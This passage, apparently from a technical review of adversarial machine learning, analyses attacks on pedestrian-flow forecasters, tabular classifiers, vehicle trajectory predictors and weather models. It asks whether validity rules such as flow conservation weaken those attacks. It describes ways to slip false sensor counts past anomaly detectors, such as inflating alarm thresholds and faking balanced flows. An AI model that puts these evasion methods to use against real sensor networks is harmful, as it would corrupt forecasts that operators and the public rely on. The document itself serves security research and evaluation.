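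The adjustment treats every alarm alike, whether or not there is an attack, so an attacker could raise the threshold by deliberately setting off alarms before starting the main attack. The operator could prevent this by leaving alarms out of the adjustment until someone has investigated them.

### One junction and three streets

Suppose that in one hour, 100 people walk into a junction from the west, 60 leave to the east and 40 leave to the north. Nobody goes indoors, and people walk in only one direction on each street. The west and east streets have counters.

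| | From the west | To the east | To the north | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True flows | 100 | 60 | 40, no counter | 0 |
| Attacker adds 10 at the west counter | 110 | 60 | 50, of whom 10 are imagined | 0 |
| Same attack, with a trustworthy counter in the north | 110 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Attacker controls the north counter as well | 110 | 60 | 50 | 0 |

The false count obeys the conservation law because ten more people could have left by the street without a counter. Adding a trustworthy counter on that street prevents this attack, but a counter that the attacker also controls gives no protection.

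The imagined people also have to go somewhere after they leave the junction. They must continue from street to street until they disappear into buildings or arrive back at the start of the west street. If they can't go indoors, their route is a loop. With counters on so few streets, the attacker will nearly always find a loop that avoids the trustworthy counters. Exceptions occur where the network is narrow. For instance, a false one-way flow on a footbridge over a river would be inconsistent if every other bridge had a trustworthy counter.

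The forecast error still limits the attacker, since a report of 110 is ten more than a perfect forecast. But the model's forecasts were off by an average of 55 people per counter, so a difference of ten would not stand out.

Melbourne's data make the attack even easier, because City of Melbourne's *pedestrian counting system monthly counts per hour* gives one total per counter, without directional readings. A total of 110 on the west street could mean that 105 people walked towards the junction and 5 walked back. The junction then has 105 arrivals and 5 + 60 + 40 = 105 departures. The other end of the street also balances, because it has five more people in each direction. The attacker no longer needs an unmetered street, and the trustworthy counter in the north makes no difference.

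An attacker can raise the total at any counter by any even number in the same way, and can lower it by an even number if enough people were walking in both directions. Directional counters would not prevent this, because a compromised one could report five extra people each way. Conservation alone therefore rules out hardly any false totals from a single counter.

The conservation law can still help the detector because the model corrects its flows by a rule learned in training, and the corrected flows may not balance even when other flows with the same counts would. The amount of protection therefore depends on the model, and only an experiment can measure it.

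### The attack margin

Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues define the damage from an attack as the change in the estimated flows, added over all segments without regard to sign and divided by the total estimated flow. They search for the most damaging attack that stays below the alarm threshold, once with the law and once without it. The attack margin is the share of the damage that the law removes:

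margin = 1 − ( worst damage with the law ) / ( worst damage without it )

A margin of zero means that the law made no difference, and a margin of one means that it prevented all the damage.

| Compromised counters | Damage without the law | Damage with the law | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 58 | 9.4% | 4.3% | 0.54 |
| 20 of 58 | 62.8% | About 51% | 0.19 |

Although the share of damage the law removes falls from 0.54 to 0.19, the law prevents more damage in absolute terms in the larger attack. It removes 5 percentage points of damage with one compromised counter and 12 with twenty. But the remaining damage grows about twelvefold, so an operator who has lost a third of the counters can't rely on the estimated flows, with or without the law.

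These percentages measure how far an attack moves the model's estimate, not how far the estimate is from the true flow, which is unknown for most streets. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues tested the model by hiding ten counters from it and using it to reconstruct their counts. Its average error was 71 people an hour, compared with 93 for a standard interpolation method. The advantage shrank with distance from a working counter and disappeared beyond four segments. Far from any counter, the attack therefore distorts estimates that were already little better than interpolation.

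The abstract also reports that the margin "collapses" to 0.09 when a distance-based graph replaces the street graph. In that test, with five compromised counters, the full system has a margin of 0.39. The distance graph links nearby places even if no street connects them, so an attacker can satisfy its version of conservation with flows that no pedestrian could follow.

Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from the conservation law rather than from comparing nearby counters. The result supports this, but the new graph also changes how the model learns and how it spreads corrections between segments, so some of the drop may have other causes. A cleaner test would keep the street graph for the model and change only the conservation equations.

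Using the law only in training gave a margin of 0.15, and using it only in the detector gave 0.21. These add up to 0.36, close to the full system's 0.39, which contradicts the paper's statement that the two effects are not additive. The results also suggest that an operator who can't retrain an existing model could still gain something from using the law in the detector.

The protection reduced accuracy only slightly. Adding the conservation law with a weight of λ = 10 raised the average forecast error by 1.5%. A much larger weight made the forecasts far worse, because the model then balanced the junctions but matched the counts less closely.

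### Why the dimension count does not predict the decline

A purely mathematical argument might seem able to predict the margin. The estimated flows consist of 9,842 numbers, so without any conditions they can change in 9,842 independent ways, or dimensions. Each uncompromised counter removes one dimension, because the change must leave its reading the same. With κ compromised counters, this leaves

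9,842 − (58 − κ)

dimensions. Conservation adds one equation per junction, 4,013 in all. One of them follows from the rest, because everyone who leaves one junction arrives at another, so the law can remove at most 4,012 dimensions.

| Compromised counters | Dimensions without the law | Most that the law can remove | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,785 | 4,012 | 41.0% |
| 20 | 9,804 | 4,012 | 40.9% |

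The share hardly changes, while the measured margin falls by almost two-thirds. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues infer that what matters is which changes the law removes, not how many. By their account, an attacker with one or two counters can't create a balanced false flow that also alters the estimate, but an attacker with twenty can fake a crowd moving through a whole district.

The first half of this explanation is doubtful, since five imagined people walking each way along one street already form a balanced flow. The second half is more plausible, because if several neighbouring counters report compatible increases, the imbalances from the model's corrections around them could largely cancel out.

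The share also stays flat for a simpler reason. With one compromised counter, 9,784 of the 9,785 dimensions redistribute people over streets that nobody measures, so they change no reading. The attacker controls only one number per hour, or twenty with twenty counters. The number of dimensions therefore mostly reflects what the operator cannot see, which is almost the same in both attacks.

Traffic engineers have been misled by a similar count. An earlier theorem stated when sensors at a few intersections would determine the flow on every road, and its proof compared the number of equations with the number of unknowns. Morrison and Martonosi (2011), in *Characteristics of Optimal Solutions to the Sensor Location Problem*, found a counterexample. Two places, E and F, each connect to the rest of the network only through junction D, and an unknown number of trips start or end at each. The known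 facts are that four vehicles go from D to each place and that eight come back in total. If S is the net number of trips that start at E, then

flow from E + flow from F = 8

flow from E − S = 4

flow from F + S = 4

The three equations have three unknowns, but the first equation is the sum of the other two, so they have more than one solution. Four vehicles could have come from each of E and F, or six from E and two from F. Trips from the two places mix at D, and no sensor further away can separate them. Morrison and Martonosi therefore require a path from each unmonitored source of traffic to a junction next to a monitored one, with no two paths sharing a junction.

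Even if an operator knew how many people entered and left every building, conservation would leave 9,842 − 4,012 = 5,830 of Melbourne's flows undetermined, so the operator would need at least that many directional readings. *Synergistic sensor location for link flow inference without path enumeration* derives such minimums for road networks. An operator with fewer sensors has to choose where to put them. Burudgunte and Silva (2024) prove in *Sensor Placement for Learning in Flow Networks* that finding the best places for a fixed number of sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues suggest choosing places that maximise the attack margin, but have not tried it.

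### A worst case found by local search

The margin depends on the most damaging hidden attack, and nobody knows what that attack is. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues look for it with a 300-step version of PGD that follows the gradient towards more damage, rounds the counts to whole numbers and shrinks any change that would set off the alarm. Such a search can stop at an attack that no small change would improve, even if a very different attack would do much more damage.

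Each damage figure is therefore a lower limit on the true worst case. The margin is based on the ratio of two such limits, so it could be too high or too low. If a better search raised the damage despite the law from 4.3% to 7%, the margin for one counter would fall from 0.54 to 0.26. If it instead raised the damage without the law from 9.4% to 12%, the margin would rise to 0.64.

The first kind of error seems more likely, because extra constraints make a gradient search harder, as they did for constrained PGD on the botnet data. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues also expect a stronger attack to lower the margin, and describe their figures as estimates, not certificates. They call the lower limit on damage "conservative", but it is optimistic for a defender, since the real damage could be greater. The uncertainty bands around their margins do not cover this problem, because they reflect differences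 between twenty sets of compromised counters, all attacked with the same search.

The theory doesn't guarantee that the margin is positive. Adding a conservation term to the score could only restrict the attacker if the threshold stayed the same, but each detector's threshold is set separately to give the same rate of false alarms. Suppose the threshold is 20 without the conservation term, and ordinary imbalances raise it to 35 with the term. An attack with perfectly balanced flows could then have a forecast error of 35 instead of 20, and might do more damage. The measured margins were all positive, but the margin might not be positive in a city where the model estimates sources and sinks badly.

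Detection times give separate evidence that the law helps. In one test, the attacker derived the false counts at five counters from a single imagined pattern of flows. The detector took a median of 31 hours to raise an alarm with the law and 95 hours without it. CATCH, the best published detector in the comparison, took 93 hours.

The result for the optimised attack is harder to interpret, because an attack that stays below the threshold should never cause an alarm. The detector with the conservation law raised one after a median of 64 hours, while the published detectors usually raised none within a week. The attack's search may have let some hours exceed the threshold, because the formula it uses to shrink the changes ignores the error already present without an attack.

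Chance may also explain the alarms. The study counts any alarm after the start of an attack as a detection, and the detector raises a false alarm in 1.1% of ordinary hours. If these false alarms were independent, the median wait for the first would be 63 hours even without an attack. The other detectors had the same false alarm rate but often took longer to raise an alarm, which suggests that false alarms come in clusters. Measuring each detector's wait on attack-free data would show how much of the 64-hour result is real detection.

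## Do validity limits make attacks weaker?

In principle, a rule about valid inputs can only weaken the best possible attack. Let P be the set of perturbations within the attacker's budget, V the set of those that also leave the input valid, and D(δ) the damage done by δ, such as the error it adds to a forecast. Every member of V is also in P, so

max D(δ) over V ≤ max D(δ) over P

An attacker who can ignore the validity limits can always copy the best attack that obeys them, so the best valid attack is never stronger than the best unrestricted one. This does not determine how much weaker the valid attack will be. To measure the difference, a study must give both attackers the same budget and goal, find the best perturbation for each, and count invalid inputs the same way for both. Published comparisons often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

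### A rule can exclude almost everything and cost nothing

Suppose a forecast depends on a cell's arrivals, a, and its departures, d. The attacker can raise or lower each by up to 20 whole taxis, and the rule requires both to change by the same amount in the same direction. Of the 41 × 41 = 1,681 possible perturbations, 41 obey the rule, so it excludes 97.6% of them. The table gives the largest upward shift in the forecast for three models.

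| Forecast | Best shift without the rule | Best shift with the rule | Loss to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + 0.5d | 30 | 30 | None |
| a − 0.5d | 30 | 10 | 67% |
| a − d | 40 | 0 | 100% |

The rule and the excluded share are the same in every row. The rows differ in whether the model is most sensitive to changes that the rule allows or to changes that it forbids.

Many studies nevertheless report the share of invalid attacks as if it measured protection. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) found that up to 80.3% of adversarial examples for network traffic from internet-connected devices were invalid, and concluded that such examples significantly overstate the real danger. That is true of the attacks they tested, but, as with the filtered attacks on loan records, the percentage is little evidence of what an attacker who knows the rules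 could achieve. It also depends on the model under attack. In their experiments, attacks computed on a multilayer perceptron were valid more often than those computed on more complex networks.

### When a valid attack beats an unrestricted one

In 2021 experiments by Simonetto and colleagues, a valid attack sometimes did better than one that ignored the validity rules, which could not happen if both attacks found their best perturbation. They attacked neural networks and random forests, which are classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees. The table compares an older attack that ignores the rules with their genetic search, MoEvA2, and gives percentages of the original records.

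| Data | Older attack: fooled | Older attack: fooled and valid | MoEvA2: fooled | MoEvA2: fooled and valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 11.86 | 0 | 61.84 | 41.51 |
| Botnet traffic | 13.02 | 0 | 7.62 | 5.41 |
| Malware | 51.99 | 0 | 100 | 39.30 |
| Web addresses | 11.25 | 8.50 | 32.06 | 31.89 |

On the loan and web address data, MoEvA2 fooled the forest with valid records about three times as often as the older attack did with any records, valid or not. The validity rules cannot have helped MoEvA2, so the older attack must have missed many perturbations that would have worked. Comparing the two algorithms therefore shows which one searches better, but not how much the rules weaken an attack.

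Comparing the last two columns also doesn't show whether the rules weaken attacks. MoEvA2's search optimizes for satisfying the rules throughout, so its "fooled" figure doesn't come from an unrestricted attack. A cleaner test would be to run the same search twice, once with the rules among its objectives and once without them.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* paired an improved gradient method with the genetic search because one method can fail where another succeeds. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses this combined attack on a newer type of model for tables of data. Even a combined attack gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could do.

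### Many success rates from one attack

Suppose a classifier gets 1,000 genuine inputs right. An attack alters all of them and fools the classifier on 900, but only 90 of those are valid. Of the 100 altered inputs that fail to fool it, 60 are valid. A study could describe this result in several ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that fool the model, valid or not | 900 / 1,000 | 90% |
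| Inputs that fool the model and are valid | 90 / 1,000 | 9% |
| Valid inputs that fool the model | 90 / 150 | 60% |
| Accuracy, with every invalid input counted as correct | 910 / 1,000 | 91% |
| Accuracy on valid inputs only | 60 / 150 | 40% |

The 9% best summarizes how this attack performs against an operator who rejects every invalid input. It may understate the model's vulnerability to valid attacks, because a search that obeyed the validity rules might succeed on 500 of the 1,000 inputs. If no attack within the budget can exceed 90%, the true figure for valid attacks is between 9% and 90%.

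The 60% figure is the easiest to misuse, because an attack that produced only one valid input would score 100% on this measure if that input fooled the model.

Reporting validity and success separately also isn't enough. For every malware file, MoEvA2 found a valid version and a version that fooled the random forest, but for only 39.30% of the files did it find a valid version that fooled the forest.

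Studies also differ in which inputs they attack. In one 2020 experiment on network traffic by Sheatsley and colleagues, the test data contained 6,416 malicious connections. The model classified 2,532 of them (39%) as benign even without an attack, so the researchers attacked only the other 3,884. The attack succeeded on nearly all of these.

Forecast errors vary in size, so a study needs to report how large they are as well as the share of attacked inputs that pass the validity check. It also needs to specify what happens after an input is rejected, because counting rejected inputs as harmless can hide damage. Suppose the operator of a crowd forecaster rejects an impossible frame and publishes the historical average instead. On TaxiBJ, that average had more than three times the error of the residual network, so an attacker who only wants worse forecasts could send impossible frames on purpose.

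### Two answers from the same research group

The 2020 paper concluded that constraints do not make a domain robust, because attacks that obeyed them still succeeded more than 95% of the time. A year later, *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, by Sheatsley and colleagues, concluded that constraints do add robustness. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples that PGD generated violated the constraints, and enforcing the constraints restored as much as 34% of the model's accuracy. Both papers used NSL-KDD, a dataset of network connections labelled as benign or as one of four attack types, but they differed in almost everything else.

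| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Other dataset | UNSW-NB15, also network traffic | Phishing and genuine web pages |
| Features | 41 and 48 | 11 and 10, after discarding the rest |
| Rules | Each network protocol allows certain features | 5,330 and 1,995 learned rules |
| Attack | Changes a few features and obeys the rules as it goes | PGD, followed by repair |
| Goal | Make malicious traffic pass as benign | Cause any wrong classification |

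Under the 2020 rules, the attack could still change many inputs. The researchers converted NSL-KDD's 41 features into 123 input values. The rules allowed a TCP connection to have non-zero values in 112 of these, compared with 27 for UDP and 29 for ICMP. The attack could also switch protocols. If it changed the service of a UDP connection to one that requires TCP, the algorithm changed the protocol to TCP and set the values that TCP forbids to zero.

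The attack needed to change only about four values on average. It often set the service to IRC, a chat system, and raised the number of files accessed, because both were strongly associated with benign traffic in the data. The rules allowed these changes and so left the model's weakest point unprotected. The altered connection obeyed the protocol but might no longer have carried out the original attack. Sheatsley and colleagues concede that this is hard to verify.

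In another test, the attacker could change only some randomly chosen features. The success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled about 12 of the 41 features, and it was slightly below 50% with five. The test used 317 malicious connections that the model classified most confidently. These are probably harder to disguise than typical connections, so changing five features might succeed more often in practice.

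In the 2021 experiment, a solver repaired the examples after the attack had run. It could change up to 20% of the features, or two of the ten in the phishing data. This gave the valid attack some extra budget, which violates the first condition of a fair comparison. But like the solver in the botnet test, this one did not take the model into account, and the model classified many of the repaired examples correctly.

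The scoring also favoured the defence, because the researchers counted an example as correctly classified if the solver could not repair it. This happened to about 40% of PGD's phishing examples. If the 34% is in percentage points, as it appears to be, the scoring rule alone could account for most or all of it. A rejected phishing page is a failed attack, but the result is for PGD with a limited repair step, so it doesn't show how well the best attack that satisfies the constraints would do.

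Their alternative attack supports this reading. It changes one feature at a time, choosing the one with the most influence. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke the rules, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of them. Because both attacks were subject to the same rules, much of the difficulty came from PGD changing every feature at once.

In early experiments, Sheatsley and colleagues also enforced the rules after every step. They describe the valid inputs as "archipelagos", small islands separated by invalid inputs, and infer that tests with ordinary attacks overestimate the danger. But a search that must stay valid at every step may miss an effective attack that it could reach only by passing through invalid inputs. A real attacker can pass through invalid inputs while computing an attack, as long as the input they finally submit is valid.

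Crowd grids are closer to the 2020 case because the neighbour-flow condition is very loose. Window consistency is more like the learned rules that PGD repeatedly violated.

### What newer tests add

Researchers still disagree about which rules an attack should obey. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found that only 33 of 53 studies considered which features an attacker can change. In 14 studies, researchers wrote the rules by hand, while 13 mostly relied on generative models, which learn to produce realistic records but often reproduce complex relations between features poorly. Attacks look stronger than they are when the rules are incomplete, and weaker when the rules are too strict.

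Some results suggest that attacks can follow validity constraints more closely without becoming less effective. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* compares its method with PGD and both of Simonetto's gradient attacks on loan records, using six relations between features. The new method fooled the network about as well as the others, with much smaller violations. Because some violation remains, an operator who checks the instalment formula exactly could still reject all of these records. The comparison would be more useful if it counted the records that satisfied all six relations.

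*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) adds a validity-enforcing step to two existing attacks, HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack, and reports that the step takes little extra computing time. Without the step, HopSkipJump produced records whose features were distributed very differently from those in the original data.

Simonetto and colleagues created extra rules as a defence. They took pairs of important features and gave the model a new input for each pair, equal to 1 if exactly one of the two features was at or above its average and 0 otherwise. An attacker who moves one feature across its average must also change the new input. Against neural networks with these additions, the success rate of the MoEvA2 attack fell from 97.48% to 80.43% on loans and from 100% to 0% on botnet traffic.

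The subset argument doesn't explain this improvement. Anyone can compute the new inputs from the old ones, so every loan record that was valid before has a valid version under the new rules, and the attacker has lost no options. Either the retrained model is harder to fool or the search has trouble keeping the extra inputs consistent. A simple attack that recomputed those inputs after every change would distinguish between these explanations.

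### Cars that must remain drivable

Self-driving cars use the recent positions of nearby vehicles to forecast where those vehicles will go. Like traffic forecasts, these predict future values from a short history. The validity rules come from mechanics, since a car cannot jump sideways or turn on the spot. The master's thesis *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Hagenus, 2024) reports attacks on a forecaster called Trajectron++ with and without such rules.

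The data came from people who drove a simulated car and turned left in front of an autonomous vehicle. The forecaster used 1.2 seconds of movement to predict the next 1.2 seconds. Every attack in the table could move a past position by at most 0.9 metres, a limit chosen to keep the car in its lane.

| Limits on the false path | Average forecast error (m) | Average acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
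| No attack | 0.115 | 0.51 |
| Distance only | 4.045 | 53.4 |
| Distance, with changes scaled to match statistics of real driving | 3.073 | 49.4 |
| Distance, with limits on acceleration and turning | 1.030 | 1.66 |
| The same, and the car must also be able to continue close to its real path | 0.250 | 0.90 |

The strongest attack required an average acceleration of more than five times gravity and turns with a radius as small as five centimetres. Scaling the changes to match driving statistics, which is meant to keep the path feasible, hardly helped. Direct limits on acceleration and turning cut the error by three-quarters, but it was still nine times the normal error.

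Part of this fall comes from allowing the attack smaller changes. It could change the car's acceleration by at most 2 m/s² from its original value at any moment, although cars can brake much harder than that. This limit keeps the false path close to the real one, so the comparison mixes the effect of staying close to the real path with the effect of keeping the path drivable. Relaxing the limit while keeping the vehicle's absolute limits would separate the two effects.

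The last row corrects a problem with the attacker's goal. If someone changes a car's recent path so that it veers left, the car may really end up further left. A forecast that follows the new path could then be right, but the study would count it as wrong because it compares the forecast with the car's original future path. Hagenus therefore also required the changed path to have a drivable continuation close to the original route. The same problem arises when an attacker sends real vehicles into a district, because they change the traffic being forecast.

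One pair of results in the thesis appears to contradict the subset argument. With unrestricted accelerations and a looser version of the distance limit, requiring the future to stay close to the original raised the error from 3.447 to 5.138 metres. In that version, the attacker sets past and future positions independently, so a rule about the future can't restrict the past positions that the model takes as input. The best attack should be equally strong in both cases, so the 49% difference must come from the search, which shows how noisy such comparisons can be.

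The rules made almost no difference for another goal. Hagenus looked for movements that would make a car hit the autonomous vehicle while the model still predicted the car's original, harmless path. The attack produced a collision in 73.6% of cases when the car could move in any way and in 72.3% when its movement had to be drivable. Drivable attacks also left the forecast closer to the original one. An attack may need only ordinary driving to cause a crash that the model doesn't expect, although it needs strange movements to make a forecast absurd.

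*STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of drivable attack on German roundabouts, with limits of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 metre. Each model makes six predictions per vehicle, and the table gives the average error of the best one, in metres.

| Model | No attack | 0.25 m limit | 0.5 m limit | 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 1.735 | 1.821 | 1.991 | 2.319 |
| AutoBot | 1.646 | 14.477 | 14.474 | 14.494 |
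| Wayformer | 1.359 | 10.178 | 10.160 | 10.228 |

As expected, ADAPT's error grows with the budget and ends up 34% higher. The other two models' errors rise to more than seven times their normal values at the smallest budget and then stop growing. Schumann and colleagues warn that an attacker may not need access to the target model, because perturbations computed for ADAPT did as much damage to AutoBot as those computed for AutoBot itself.

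These results may be caused by smoothing, which the attack applies to every path to keep its accelerations reasonable. All the altered data share this smoothing, so it could explain why neither the size of the attack nor its target seems to matter. ADAPT's forecasts sometimes improved on data altered to fool other models, but AutoBot and Wayformer might react badly to smoothed paths. Testing those two models on smoothed data without an attack would show whether valid attacks are as damaging as they look here.

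### Weather measurements

Weather forecasting combines measurements from many sources, which gives attackers many places to interfere. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) presents an attack on GenCast, a Google model that outperforms the best traditional system for medium-range forecasts. The attack subtly changes the measurements, and the paper investigates whether anyone could detect the changes under theoretically ideal conditions.

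To measure how much physical validity limits weaken an attack, one would run it twice with the same budget, once without the limits and once obeying rules such as the relation between wind and air pressure. Real measurements contain errors, so a check on these relations has to tolerate some disagreement, and subtle changes may fit within that tolerance.

GenCast also uses its own forecasts as input for later ones, which could make small valid changes more dangerous than for a model that forecasts a single half-hour. If an error grew by 30% at every step, it would be almost 14 times as large after ten steps. A rule that limited the attacker to a tenth of the usual change would then delay the damage by only about nine steps.

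### Training on impossible attacks

Adversarial training on inputs that could never occur can still help the defender, because the valid perturbations are a subset of P. If no perturbation in P can do more than a certain amount of damage, no valid one can either. A model that withstood every perturbation within the budget would not need validity checks against attacks of that size.

Ordinary attacks also take much less computation than realistic ones. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) examines whether they can replace realistic attacks in training, using text classification, botnet detection and malware classification. It concludes that training on unrealistic examples can protect a model against realistic ones, but only under specific conditions.

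Going by the subset argument, training can fail in at least two ways. It covers only the attacks that the search finds, and a weak search may miss the valid ones that matter. Valid attacks can also lie outside the training budget. Zhang's false traffic jam had no budget, which may be one reason training on scattered false readings helped Graph WaveNet so little.

Simonetto and colleagues found that validity alone doesn't make training examples useful. They retrained their loan classifier on valid records from two different attacks, using the same number of examples made from the same original records. The table gives each attack's success rate against the resulting models.

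| Training | Success of constrained PGD | Success of MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 9.85% | 97.48% |
| Constrained PGD | 8.78% | 94.90% |
| MoEvA2 | 2.70% | 85.20% |

Training on MoEvA2's records protected the classifier against both attacks better than training on constrained PGD's records did. Constrained PGD rarely found a valid record that succeeded, and training on its examples seems to have helped little. Even with the better training, 85.20% of attacks still succeeded, though MoEvA2 had four times its training budget in the test.

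Retraining on MoEvA2's examples helped much more on some datasets than on others. It reduced the attack's success rate against the botnet neural network from 100% to 0.8%. Against the random forests, the rate fell from 41.51% to 3.90% on loans but only from 39.30% to 37.69% on malware.

A direct test for crowd forecasting would be to train one model on ordinary PGD attacks and another on valid attacks, with the same computing time for each. Ordinary PGD would produce more examples in that time, but the valid attack's examples would be more relevant. Attacking both models with several kinds of valid perturbation, including some larger than any used in training, would show whether the number of training examples or their relevance matters more.
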